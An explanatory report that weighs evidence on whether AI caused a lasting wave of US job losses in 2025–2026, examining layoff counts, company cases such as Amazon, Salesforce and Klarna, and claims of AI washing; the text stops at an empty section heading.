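# Did the AI-linked layoffs and hiring slowdown of 2025 begin a lasting wave of job losses?

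## What happened in 2025 and what the claim of an AI job-loss wave means

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code on request. It reached the general public in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and economists have debated its effect on employment since then. The debate intensified in 2025, when large American employers began to cite AI as they cut staff or froze hiring, and university graduates had unusual trouble finding a first job. Many reports described these two developments as the start of a lasting wave of job losses.

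### The events of 2025

The alarm about AI and jobs started with recent graduates. On 30 April 2025, the journalist Derek Thompson reported in The Atlantic's *Something Alarming Is Happening to the Job Market* that their unemployment rate had reached 5.8%, according to the New York Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank. Young graduates have almost always had a lower unemployment rate than the workforce as a whole, but Thompson noted that their relative position was now the worst in at least four decades. He offered three possible explanations: AI, a youth job market that had never fully recovered from the 2008 recession and the pandemic, and a degree that no longer gives the advantage it did 15 years ago. The rate had hardly changed a year later, at about 5.7% for the first quarter of 2026, according to the New York Fed.

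On 27 May the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, in *Educated but unemployed, a rising reality for US college grads* (2025), attributed the rise mainly to a change in technology companies' hiring while the supply of graduates was growing fast. It also reported signs that AI was displacing entry-level positions. Two days later the news site Axios made AI's effect the headline of its story, *AI is keeping recent college grads out of work* (2025). David Waldron, in *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?*, traces most of the later stories about struggling graduates to the New York Fed's and Oxford Economics' reports. In the same week as the Axios story, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, forecast in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

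Over the summer, Beatrice Nolan (2025) reported in *AI-driven layoffs are shrinking the job market for recent grads* that the head of Shopify, the online-shop company, had told staff to expect no new hires for work that AI could do. She also cited figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts. Of more than 806,000 American cuts announced in the first seven months of the year, the firm linked just over 10,000 to AI. The official jobs figures for July were also weak, though economists mostly blamed uncertainty over tariffs.

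In August three Stanford economists, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, released the first version of a study of payroll records covering millions of workers. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 13% since ChatGPT appeared, while employment of older workers had held steady or risen. Thompson wrote in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People* that he was again thinking of changing his mind about the question.

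The large corporate cuts came in the autumn. On 28 October Amazon announced it would lay off about 14,000 corporate employees, and the same day the delivery company UPS said it had cut 14,000 management positions and 34,000 operational ones during the year. By mid-November the telecoms company Verizon was preparing to cut 15,000 workers, as ABC News reported in *Should recent layoffs at major companies worry you?* (2025). A government shutdown had delayed the monthly jobs reports, so these announcements could not yet be checked against official statistics, and statisticians never collected the household survey for October.

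Hiring was weak throughout 2025, and weaker than people knew at the time. In *The Employment Situation* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of 2025 job growth from 584,000 to 181,000, or about 15,000 a month in an economy with some 158 million payroll jobs. Employment fell in four months of the year. But unemployment rose only from 4.0% in January to 4.4% in December.

### Hires, layoffs and other basic terms

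The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey* counts hires and separations separately. A hire is any addition to an employer's payroll during the month, and a separation is any departure. Separations consist of quits, "layoffs and discharges", and a small remainder such as retirements and deaths. "Layoffs and discharges" also includes people fired for misconduct and seasonal workers whose season has ended.

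Suppose an office starts the year with 100 people. Over the year, five quit, the employer lays off one, and it hires four. That makes four hires and six separations, one of them a layoff, and leaves 98 people. If the employer instead lays off nobody and hires nobody, but five people still quit, the office shrinks to 95 without a single layoff.

Nationally, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 63.0 million hires and 62.8 million separations in 2025 (*Job Openings and Labor Turnover*, 2026). The difference is close to the year's net job growth. Layoffs and discharges rose by 1.2 million over 2024, to 21.2 million, but this was roughly offset by a fall of 1.3 million in quits. Hires fell by 1.5 million.

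This is why it matters to distinguish displacement from AI-attributed layoffs. Displacement is the loss of a job, or of a job that an employer would have offered, because AI does the work. An AI-attributed layoff is one for which the employer, or someone who tracks layoffs, names AI as a reason. If a law firm doesn't replace a departing paralegal because software now drafts the documents, that is displacement without a layoff. If a retailer hired too many people in 2021 and mentions AI when it dismisses them, those are AI-attributed layoffs, but AI may not have displaced anyone.

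Economists call the conditions of 2025 a low-hire, low-fire labour market, in which employers take on few people and dismiss few. In April 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, hires were 3.2% of employment and separations 3.1%, so employment grew slightly even though hiring was close to its weakest since 2013. Slow hiring mostly affects people without a job, especially the young, because they depend on new vacancies. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) gives this as the reason that a hiring slowdown reaches young people first, with or without AI. Low hiring with few layoffs is historically unusual, because hiring and quitting usually fall in recessions, when layoffs are high. The Cleveland Fed's *The "Low-Hire, Low-Fire" Labor Market* (2026) links the present weakness in hiring and quitting to a decline in job turnover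 that goes back to the 1980s or earlier.

An occupation's AI exposure is the extent to which AI could do, or already does, its tasks. Exposure is high for software developers and customer service agents and low for home health aides. Researchers often sort occupations into five equal groups by exposure and compare the top group with the bottom one. High exposure does not mean that workers will be harmed. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), gives the example of a call centre where an AI assistant raised the number of issues that agents resolved per hour by 15%. The employer may then need fewer agents or take more calls, depending on how many customers want to call.

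The last term, counterfactual, means what employment would have been without AI. Researchers can't observe this, so they estimate it, usually from a group that AI has affected less. Suppose a country had 1,000 young software developers in 2022 and has 950 now, a loss of 50. If employment of young people in less exposed jobs grew by 10% over the same years, equal growth would have given 1,100 developers, so the shortfall is 150. The Stanford figures are shortfalls of this kind. In its August 2026 revision, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of young workers in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as employment of people their age in less exposed ones. If something other than AI also held back developers but not home health aides, the shortfall of 150 includes its effect too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues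 describe their results as early indicators, not causal estimates.

### Four questions inside one claim

The claim that AI has started a lasting wave of job losses combines at least four questions: whether AI caused the cuts, how many jobs are involved, how widely the effects have spread, and whether they last. People often use evidence on one of these questions to answer another.

Amazon's job cuts show how hard it can be to tell why a company laid people off. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had warned in June 2025 that AI tools would lead to fewer corporate jobs, and in October the company said it wanted to reduce bureaucracy and invest in its "biggest bets", including AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) also described the cuts as compensation for over-hiring during the pandemic, when Amazon's workforce had doubled (Fortune, 2025). Cuts attributed to AI are displacement only if software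 now does the work of the people who left. The company might instead have wanted to use their salaries to pay for data centres, or it might have engaged in AI washing, which means crediting AI with a decision made for other reasons.

Large layoff announcements can still be a small share of layoffs nationally. The 14,000 people at Amazon were about 4% of its corporate staff. Challenger, Gray & Christmas explicitly linked 17,375 announced cuts to AI from January to September 2025, according to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025), while employers laid off or discharged about 1.8 million people in an average month of that year. But layoff counts leave out jobs that employers never advertised. Nolan cites an Oxford Economics estimate that 85% of the recent rise in unemployment came from new entrants struggling to find work, so reduced hiring, whatever its cause, could account for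 more of the lost jobs than layoffs do.

Spread means which firms, occupations and age groups are affected. Job prospects for young programmers can worsen sharply while national unemployment hardly changes, and a few well-known companies can cut staff while others hire. "You can't look at a few companies," the labour economist Ioana Marinescu told ABC News.

Jobs lost in a downturn mostly return in some form when demand recovers. A firm that dismisses 100 support agents and never rehires them has made a permanent cut, but a wave requires further cuts to follow, at that firm or elsewhere. AI could have caused every one of the Amazon cuts and still have had only a tiny national effect. It could also permanently close off entry-level jobs in a few occupations without ever affecting other workers.

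### Four readings of the same year

People who look at the same events have come to four broad conclusions about them.

One claim is that a general wave of job losses has begun. *Behind the Curtain* predicts that companies will stop opening new jobs, then stop replacing people who leave, and then replace the remaining staff with AI agents, which are programs that carry out whole tasks on their own. Axios expected the change to come "gradually and then suddenly". On this account, a hiring freeze without many layoffs is the first stage, so the low layoffs of 2025 are not evidence against it.

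A narrower view is that AI is reducing entry-level hiring and little else. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no evidence of economy-wide displacement, only the gap among young workers. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), Brynjolfsson attributes the gap to AI models lacking the unwritten knowledge that comes with experience, so that senior workers compete with them less. Matthew Martin, who wrote the Oxford Economics briefing, suggested to Axios that beginners lose out because more senior workers get more done.

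Others see an ordinary slowdown that is being blamed on AI. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said in autumn 2025 that AI was probably having some effect but was "not the main thing driving it". The economist Torsten Slok, whose analysis Fortune (2026) reported, dates the split between young graduates and everyone else to about April 2022, months before ChatGPT. He also points out that the industries most exposed to AI are unusually sensitive to interest rates, trade disputes and falling immigration. These are confounders, overlapping causes that could make an ordinary slowdown hit exposed jobs hardest even if AI had no effect.

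The remaining possibility is that the main effect is still to come. SIEPR notes that firms invested heavily in personal computers in the 1980s but saw measurable economic returns only in the late 1990s, after they had retrained workers and reorganised. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment (Fortune, 2026). Even if he is right, Amodei's forecast could still come true. However, almost any present-day result fits this reading unless its supporters give a date by which the effect should appear.

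Few people who hold these views have spelled out what the data should show if they are right, but the mechanisms imply fairly different patterns.

| Reading | Layoffs | Hiring | Older workers | After interest rates fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general wave has begun | Low at first, then rising across exposed occupations | Falls first and goes on falling | Lose jobs in exposed occupations, after the young | Exposed jobs keep shrinking while others recover |
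| AI reduces entry-level hiring only | Little change | Falls for beginners in exposed occupations | Keep their jobs and may gain | Beginners' hiring in exposed jobs stays low |
| An ordinary slowdown with an AI label | Low unless the economy weakens further | Weak in most occupations, worst where firms are sensitive to interest rates | Safe at first; if layoffs spread, exposure to AI makes little difference | Hiring recovers, in exposed jobs too |
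| The main effect is delayed | No clear AI effect yet; a rise later | No clear AI effect yet; a fall later | Little change yet; some lose jobs later | Hiring may recover, then weaken in exposed jobs as firms reorganise |

Weak hiring of young people, the most widely reported fact of 2025, fits the first three rows equally well. The rows differ more on what happens to experienced workers in exposed occupations and what happens when borrowing gets cheaper. The readings can also be true at the same time. Thompson noted in The Atlantic that firms tend to use recessions to cut less efficient workers and get more out of the technology they have, so a slowdown might speed up displacement that would otherwise have taken years.

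The Federal Reserve began to create the conditions for the interest-rate test when it cut rates in September 2025. After that meeting, Powell described a "low-firing, low-hiring environment" (Fortune, 2025). The test is less conclusive than it looks in the table, because lower rates would not stop the population ageing, which explains part of the long fall in turnover. They would not reverse remote work either, which the Harvard economist David Deming told OPB he thinks is a likelier cause of the fall in junior hiring than AI. If entry-level jobs don't return as borrowing gets cheaper, AI will be only one of several possible explanations.

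## Judging news reports and company statements that blame AI

Most people have heard the claim of an AI job-loss wave through stories about particular companies. Such a story can't establish a national wave, but it can offer evidence about why that company cut jobs, since the company is better placed than any statistician to know whether software now does what its staff used to do. However, companies rarely publish enough to show whether AI was the cause, and they can mean several different things when they link a job cut to AI.

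### Automation, anticipation and paying for AI

Suppose an insurer employs 100 people to handle claims. If it installs software that settles 30% of the claims and then dismisses 30 handlers, it has automated their work. If it dismisses them in January because it expects the software to work by June, it is cutting jobs in anticipation of automation. If it instead dismisses 30 people in marketing to pay for the software, it is cutting jobs to finance AI, although software hasn't taken over their work.

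Only automation is clearly displacement. The reason for a job cut also affects how long the loss is likely to last. Automated jobs stay gone for as long as the software works. An employer that cut jobs in anticipation of automation may have to rehire if the software works less well than expected. The insurer that cut its marketing staff still has marketing to do, and it might hire again once it has finished paying for the software.

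Real announcements often mix these motives. Claims Journal's *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs* (2026) reported that Allianz Partners, the German insurer's travel insurance and assistance arm, planned to cut up to 1,800 jobs while it was still introducing AI. Those cuts look at least partly anticipatory. In the same month, Snape's *Are insurers cutting jobs before AI proves its value?* (2026) reported that insurers were cutting jobs and putting the savings into technology, and that it was unclear whether the technology was delivering what they expected.

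### Five questions to ask

These questions help separate the motives. They are in order because a report that fails the first often contains little that helps answer the rest.

1. **Who names AI?** It may be the company, an executive speaking off the cuff, an outside analyst or only the reporter. It is worth finding the original statement, which is often short.
2. **Is AI already doing the work?** Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, advises people to read past the headline, where they will often find a company saying "We expect that AI will cover this work". Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction*, quotes his verdict on such companies: "They're just hoping."
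3. **Which tasks?** Outsiders can check a claim that software answers two thirds of customer enquiries. They can't check a claim that AI makes the company more agile.
4. **Did total headcount fall?** A company may shrink one department and expand another, or replace employees with contractors.
5. **What else was happening at the firm?** Falling profits, rising costs or too much hiring a few years earlier could each explain a cut without AI.

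A case passes a question if the answer makes displacement more likely, so it passes the last question only if the cut has no other obvious reason.

### Amazon

Amazon's October 2025 cuts are among the best-known cases, but they are weak evidence that AI replaced workers. In Amazon's message to staff, Beth Galetti, its head of human resources, attributed the 14,000 job cuts to "reducing bureaucracy, removing layers, and shifting resources". She mentioned AI only when explaining why a company that was doing well would cut jobs. She said AI lets companies innovate much faster, so Amazon needed fewer layers of management to keep up. She didn't name any task that AI had taken over.

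Two days later the chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon's 14,000 layoffs weren't about cutting costs*). He said the reason was culture and denied that the decision was really financial. Business was good, with sales up 13% for the quarter according to Gizmodo. In January 2026 Amazon announced about 16,000 more cuts, again citing layers and bureaucracy, but this time Galetti didn't cite AI as a reason (Amazon, 2026).

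Amazon did plan a net cut in headcount, at least in its offices. Galetti said it would hire in some areas and cut in others, and that the 14,000 was the overall reduction. But Amazon's pandemic hiring was an obvious alternative to AI as an explanation, since a company that doubles its workforce so fast can easily end up with too many managers.

Jassy's "not right now" and his June forecast both allow for AI-driven cuts later, so expectations about AI may have played some part in the decision. Nothing in the public statements suggests that software was already doing the work of the 14,000 employees.

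### Salesforce, Klarna and Block

The business-software company Salesforce has a stronger claim to have automated work. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast around the start of September 2025 that he had cut customer support from 9,000 people to about 5,000 because he needed fewer people. He said AI agents were handling about half of customer conversations. Salesforce passes the first three questions because it names AI, describes it as already in use, and identifies the work.

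Salesforce later explained that it no longer needed to fill support jobs when people left, and that it had moved hundreds of support staff into sales and other departments. The 4,000 is therefore the fall in the support department's headcount, and Salesforce must have dismissed fewer people than that. It would still be displacement if AI removed the need to replace people who left. But Salesforce sells the AI product that it credits with the reduction, so Benioff's claim also advertised that product.

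Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna's workforce fell from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 at the end of 2024, mostly because it stopped hiring and let people leave. The assistant can't have caused the whole decline, because it did only customer service. Klarna was also already cutting costs in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

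In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that the quality of its service had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. But it kept using the AI assistant, and later that year it said the assistant was doing the work of about 850 agents, so the many commentators who took the change as proof that the automation had failed went too far. Klarna seems to have automated a large amount of routine customer service work, but cut too deeply into the rest because it expected too much of AI.

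Block, the American payments company, made much larger cuts and explained them much more vaguely. Jack Dorsey, who runs it, told staff in February 2026 that the company would shrink from more than 10,000 people to just under 6,000. He said business was strong and AI tools allowed smaller teams to do more. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, lists Block with Snap and Atlassian among the technology companies that attributed large cuts in 2026 to AI.

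Block passes the first and fourth questions easily. But Dorsey's remarks about smaller teams don't establish which of the 4,000 jobs software could already do. The company had also more than tripled its staff between 2019 and 2023, so someone who thinks it hired too many people then would have predicted a large cut with or without AI.

### Procter & Gamble and Allstate

By late 2026, AI had also become a common explanation for job cuts outside the technology industry. Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks announced job cuts, said that consumer products makers and insurers were now "tying AI and automation to long-term plans", according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). He gave Procter & Gamble (P&G) and Allstate as examples, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026).

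P&G plans to cut 20% to 30% of the jobs, including contractors, in its product-supply division, which makes and ships its goods, by 2030. In the remarks reported in Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026), the division's head, Luc Reynaert, told an investor meeting about automation and lower supply-chain costs but didn't mention AI. Factories had automated packing and warehouse work for decades before ChatGPT. The chief executive told the same meeting that P&G was using more AI to speed up its processes, so AI may well be part of the plan, but nobody outside the company can tell how large a part.

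Procter & Gamble (P&G) gave no headcount. *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (trend, 2026) cites an earlier filing in which P&G counted 52,000 employees in the affected areas, across 35 countries. That would imply roughly 10,000 to 16,000 job cuts, before any adjustment for contractors. *P&G's automation push puts up to 30% of supply jobs at risk* (Sellers, 2026) reaches a similar range from the annual report. It also describes another strong motive for the cuts: P&G expects higher commodity costs to reduce its after-tax profit by about $1.4 billion in the current financial year.

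These are targets for the next four years, so most of the losses haven't happened yet, but they may already have affected the layoff figures. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 16,807 announced cuts in consumer products for November 2026 and 15,790 in Ohio, where P&G has its headquarters. The Ohio figure was 1,380 a year earlier. P&G's plan probably explains most of that jump. If so, one month's count of American job cuts includes a worldwide target for 2030.

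Allstate offers more evidence on the second question because it names a specific task that AI already does. Its chief executive said in November that its AI assistant had expanded to handle millions of service calls, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Allstate's AI assistant ALLIE is scaling to millions of calls* (2026). But this doesn't show that the assistant replaced particular jobs, because it might also answer calls that used to wait in a queue. Allstate was also under financial pressure. Its third-quarter profit fell by nearly 45% after heavy catastrophe losses, according to Hemenway's *Allstate Q3 Net Income Drops About 45% on Higher Catastrophe Losses* (2026).

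| Case | Does the company blame AI? | Is AI already doing the work? | Are the tasks specific? | Did headcount fall? | Free of other obvious reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2025 | No, AI is only background | No sign of it | No | Yes, in corporate jobs | No, very fast earlier growth |
| Salesforce, 2025 | Yes | Yes, for about half of conversations | Yes, customer support | Yes in support, partly through transfers | Unclear |
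| Klarna, 2024–25 | Yes | Yes, but quality suffered | Yes, customer chats | Yes, mostly without layoffs | No, it was already cutting costs |
| Block, 2026 | Yes | Only in general terms | No | Yes, by about 4,000 | No, staff had more than tripled |
| P&G, 2026 | It says "automation" | Partly, but the plan runs to 2030 | Only broadly, plants and logistics | Mostly still to come | No, rising costs |
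| Allstate, 2026 | Yes, according to Challenger | Yes, for service calls | Yes, but the link to cuts is unclear | Unclear | No, lower profit |

The most convincing cases, Salesforce and Klarna, both involve customer support. That makes sense, because support consists of many short written exchanges and companies already measure how many each agent completes. The two cases are decent evidence that AI has displaced some support staff, but they don't help much in judging whether it displaced the managers at Amazon or the engineers at Block.

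### How the press covered the autumn 2025 cuts

Galetti's message was public, so anyone can compare it with the coverage. *Amazon set to cut 14,000 jobs from corporate workforce* (Haworth, 2025) stayed close to the message and led with bureaucracy and layers. The Associated Press story *Amazon is pushing out thousands of workers into a job market* (Chapman, 2025) and WYSU's *Amazon lays off thousands of corporate workers* (2025) reported the cuts alongside Amazon's rising spending on AI and its savings elsewhere. This is a reasonable reading of "shifting resources", though Jassy soon denied that the motive was financial.

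Other outlets went further. The headline of CRN's *Amazon Confirms 14,000 Layoffs; Says 'AI' Innovation Reason For 'Reducing Roles'* presented a remark about the pace of innovation as the reason for the cuts. TechRepublic's *Amazon Cuts 14,000 Corporate Jobs, Citing AI as 'Most Transformative Technology'* (2025) described the company as "shifting work toward automation", which nothing in Galetti's message supports. A day later Axios listed Amazon's layoffs together with slower hiring at JPMorgan and Walmart and added, "All cited AI." That is literally true of Amazon, but it leaves out how small a part AI played in the company's explanation.

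The Wall Street Journal covered the wider run of layoffs on 28 October. Its headline, reproduced in Employment Law Information Network's *Tens of Thousands of White-Collar Jobs Are Disappearing* (2025), ended with the words "as AI Starts to Bite". "As" can mean "because" or "while", so the headline suggests that AI caused the layoffs without quite asserting it. The line beneath it mentioned companies from Amazon to Target and an unwelcoming job market, but not AI. ABC7 News' *Amazon cuts 14,000 corporate jobs as spending on artificial intelligence accelerates* has the same ambiguity, though the supposed link is to spending on AI. Not all of the autumn's cuts came with an AI explanation. UPS said it wanted an operating model "more responsive to market dynamics", ABC News reported.

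News reports also gave inconsistent figures for the size of layoffs. Amazon was cutting 14,000 jobs, or 4% of its roughly 350,000 corporate employees, according to Entrepreneur's *Amazon CEO Reveals the Real Reason Behind the Company's 14,000 Job Cuts*. WYSU called it about 4% of the workforce, which would have meant some 60,000 people. KQED's *The 'Great Flattening'* put the cut at 10% of Amazon's white-collar workforce. That figure probably came from a Reuters story, based on anonymous sources, that Amazon might cut up to 30,000 corporate jobs. Retail Dive kept this estimate separate from the confirmed number and noted that Amazon wouldn't comment on it. The estimate turned out to be about right after the January cuts, but in November 2025 the 10% figure should not have been paired with the 14,000 confirmed cuts.

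The layoffs were real, and most of these outlets quoted Galetti accurately later in their stories. But few people read that far, so the headline and the list of similar companies lead readers to treat a cut that the company blamed on bureaucracy as evidence of automation.

### The argument that companies are AI washing

Exaggeration can also start with the companies themselves. On 7 January 2026 the forecasting firm Oxford Economics argued that companies didn't appear to be replacing workers with AI on a significant scale, and that some were probably trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story". In May 2025 the same firm had seen signs of AI displacing entry-level workers. As Lichtenberg explains, its January argument was mainly about investors. Crediting AI lets a chief executive appear to have a plan instead of admitting to a problem such as weak demand or over-hiring.

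Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre that tracks AI's effect on employment, made a similar case in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026). She thinks blaming AI spares executives from telling investors that they mismanaged the company or struggled with tariffs, falling immigration and uncertain policy.

Companies do have an incentive to blame AI for layoffs. Block's shares jumped by more than 20% in after-hours trading when it announced its cuts. Cappelli told Lichtenberg about earlier research on companies that announced layoffs that never took place, because investors tended to reward the news. Share prices stopped rising once investors noticed. The same could happen with AI announcements, and the incentive would then fade.

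However, a motive to exaggerate doesn't prove that any given company did so. Oxford Economics used the word "suspect", and its evidence was about the whole economy. Productivity wasn't speeding up as it should if machines were replacing people on a large scale, and employers had named AI in only 4.5% of the job cuts they announced in the first eleven months of 2025. False claims about AI could therefore account for no more than 4.5% of those cuts. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) reports that AI's share of announced cuts rose to around 20% by October 2026. That rise could reflect more AI washing, more genuine automation, or both.

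Amazon is an odd example of AI washing, although Rogelberg's article discusses them together. The company told staff that the cuts were about bureaucracy, and Jassy played down AI when speaking to investors, the audience AI washing is supposed to appeal to.

### Why companies might hide AI's role

Companies also have an incentive to play down AI's role in layoffs. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from August 2025, which Rogelberg cites, 71% of Americans feared that AI would put people permanently out of work. A company that says it has replaced staff with software risks angering customers and making its remaining employees fear for their jobs. Amazon also needs local consent for its data centres, and Cameron reports that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against development in November 2026. A company in that position could sensibly prefer to explain layoffs as a reduction in layers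 of management.

A company can hide automation most easily by not announcing it. If it leaves support jobs empty when people resign, as Salesforce did, it may have no layoff to explain. The public might never have heard about Salesforce's unfilled jobs if its CEO, Marc Benioff, hadn't mentioned them. Company statements could therefore understate total displacement even if many of the most prominent ones exaggerate it.

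This reply is plausible but hard to test, because a company hiding AI's role would say the same thing as one where AI played no role. Jassy may have been concealing AI's role, but his forecast in June and denial in October are just as consistent with him expecting AI to replace office staff in a few years and thinking it hasn't yet. Amazon's later hiring would be better evidence than either statement. If its output grows for several years and it never refills the roles, automation becomes a more likely explanation, although a leaner management structure could produce the same result.

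The AI-washing argument also hardly applies to cuts that pay for AI. A company that dismisses people to fund data centres can truthfully blame AI, even if the dismissed employees' work still needs doing. Without AI, those people might have kept their jobs, so in one sense AI did cause the losses. But the size of such cuts depends on how much the company wants to spend and how easily it can borrow, so it could dismiss 10,000 people to pay for software that turns out to be useless.

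## Judging counts of layoffs attributed to AI

Company cases don't show how many jobs are involved nationally, so most reports rely on the monthly count of announced job cuts from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers pay to help dismissed staff find new work. The firm has recorded AI as a separate reason for cuts since 2023. Its count is a good record of how often employers blame AI for job cuts, but a poor measure of how many people have lost work because of AI.

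### How Challenger builds its count

Each month Challenger, Gray & Christmas adds up the job cuts that US-based employers have announced and sorts them by industry, state and reason. Because the number of announced plans is fairly small, one large employer can change the monthly total a lot. The firm's *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025) counted nearly 450 plans that month, totaling 153,074 job cuts.

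An announced job cut may not lead to a layoff. CME Group (2026), the exchange operator, explains in its notes on the data that a planned cut may eliminate a vacancy or a job the company had only intended to create. The company may also reach its target by not replacing people who leave, or it may drop the plan. Challenger also counts early-retirement offers. It records each plan at its announced size and doesn't check whether the company makes the cuts.

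Suppose a bank announces that AI will allow it to cut 1,000 jobs over three years. Challenger adds 1,000 to its count that month. If 600 people then leave voluntarily and the bank cancels 200 of the cuts, it lays off only 200 people.

Each cut is also counted under only one reason. In the table for 2025 in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Fall to Lowest Level in 17 Months* (2026), the cuts listed by reason, including "No Reason Provided", add up exactly to the year's total of 1,206,374. A company may blame AI, weak demand and a merger in the same statement, but the table cannot show that a job was lost to all three.

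That table lists 54,836 cuts under AI and another 20,219 under "Technological Update (possibly AI)". Challenger uses the second category when a company gives new technology as the main reason for layoffs and alludes to AI without directly linking it to the cuts. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026) gives an example from Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx. A union said AI was pushing out a dozen nurses there, but hospital leaders called that description misleading. The hospital's software supplier advertises AI tools, but the hospital hadn't made clear which product it was using, so Challenger put the cuts under "possibly AI".

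This is a sensible way to handle an unclear case, but it means the count depends on judgement as well as on what employers say. Anyone who quotes a figure for AI-attributed layoffs should say whether it includes the second line.

### AI-attributed cuts in 2025 and 2026

From January to November 2025, employers attributed 54,694 of 1,170,821 announced cuts to AI, according to Blumenfeld. Giella (2026) reported in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI in the same months of 2026. That was about 21% of the 692,510 cuts in Blumenfeld's latest count.

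The monthly figures below come from Challenger's reports and press accounts of them. The AI figures for July and for the two-month rows are differences between running totals.

| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 31,039 | 153,074 | 20% |
| November 2025 | 6,280 | 71,321 | 9% |
| December 2025 | 142 | 35,553 | 0.4% |
| January 2026 | 7,624 | 108,435 | 7% |
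| February–March 2026 | 20,021 | 108,927 | 18% |
| April 2026 | 21,490 | 83,387 | 26% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| June 2026 | 14,029 | 45,849 | 31% |
| July 2026 | 10,970 | 33,429 | 33% |
| August–September 2026 | 7,423 | 96,162 | 8% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |

The AI count varies greatly from month to month. October 2025 accounted for more than half of that year's total. In October 2026 the count fell to its lowest level of the year, then rose more than sixteenfold in November to the 20,992 that CFi.CN reported. These swings make either month of little use for judging a trend.

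A few large announcements probably explain most of these swings. If Challenger attributed all of Procter & Gamble's planned cuts to AI, that one worldwide target for 2030 accounts for about half or more of November's AI count.

Challenger attributed 31,039 job cuts to AI in October 2025. Its published totals don't show which companies it listed under each reason, but the AI figure probably includes Amazon's 14,000 cuts, because technology companies announced only 33,281 that month, according to CME Group. If so, nearly half of the month's AI total comes from a decision that Amazon attributed to bureaucracy.

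### Why AI's share rose so quickly

Reports often give AI's share of announced job cuts instead of the number attributed to AI. That share can rise because employers name AI more often or because they announce fewer cuts for other reasons, and both happened between 2025 and 2026.

Employers attributed 54,694 of 1,170,821 job cuts to AI from January to November 2025, or 4.7%. Oxford Economics gave 4.5% for those eleven months, but that figure matches the full-year share, which was lower because employers attributed hardly any cuts to AI in December.

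The 2025 total was also unusually large because of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a federal cost-cutting programme. Challenger linked 293,753 announced cuts to it, among federal employees and contractors. Without them, AI's share is 54,694 ÷ 877,068, or 6.2%. Econbrowser's *Announced Job Layoffs Attributed to AI* (2026) also reports 6.2%, but it keeps the DOGE cuts and adds the "possibly AI" line to the AI count. Removing the DOGE cuts and adding that line gives 8.5%, which is about the highest reasonable estimate of the 2025 share.

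In 2026, 142,393 of the 692,510 announced job cuts were attributed to AI, or 20.6%. The number of AI-attributed cuts was 2.6 times the 2025 figure, but their share was 4.4 times as large because total announced cuts fell 41%. If employers had announced as many cuts as they did in 2025, the same 142,393 would have been 12.2% of the total.

The end of the DOGE cuts accounts for much of that fall, but only a small part of the rise in AI's share. Employers did name AI far more often in 2026, and AI's share still rises from about 6% to 21% if one leaves government job cuts out of both years and assumes that none of them were attributed to AI.

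Employers didn't necessarily cut more jobs overall. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026) compared 2026 with 2024, before DOGE, and found roughly equal totals through May. By the end of November, the 2026 total was about 30,000 lower than in the same months of 2024. AI-attributed cuts were at least 125,000 higher, even if all of the roughly 17,000 cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2023 and 2024 came in those months of 2024.

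One possible explanation is AI washing, in which companies attribute to AI cuts they would have called restructuring two years ago. Or AI may really have caused more cuts while other causes, such as falling demand, became less important. The technology industry provides some evidence of AI washing. Fox Business' *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month* (2026) reported that technology was the main industry citing AI when AI-attributed cuts reached their record in May. Yet the technology industry's announced cuts for the first eleven months rose by only about 25,000 from 2025 to 2026, while AI-attributed cuts across all industries rose by nearly 88,000. Some of that increase came from other industries, so the comparison is only suggestive.

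Challenger, Gray & Christmas said in its *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026) for January that it was difficult to tell how much AI was affecting layoffs. If AI starts to cause many additional cuts, the total number of cuts should eventually rise along with AI's share of it, but so far the total has not risen.

### AI-attributed cuts compared with all layoffs

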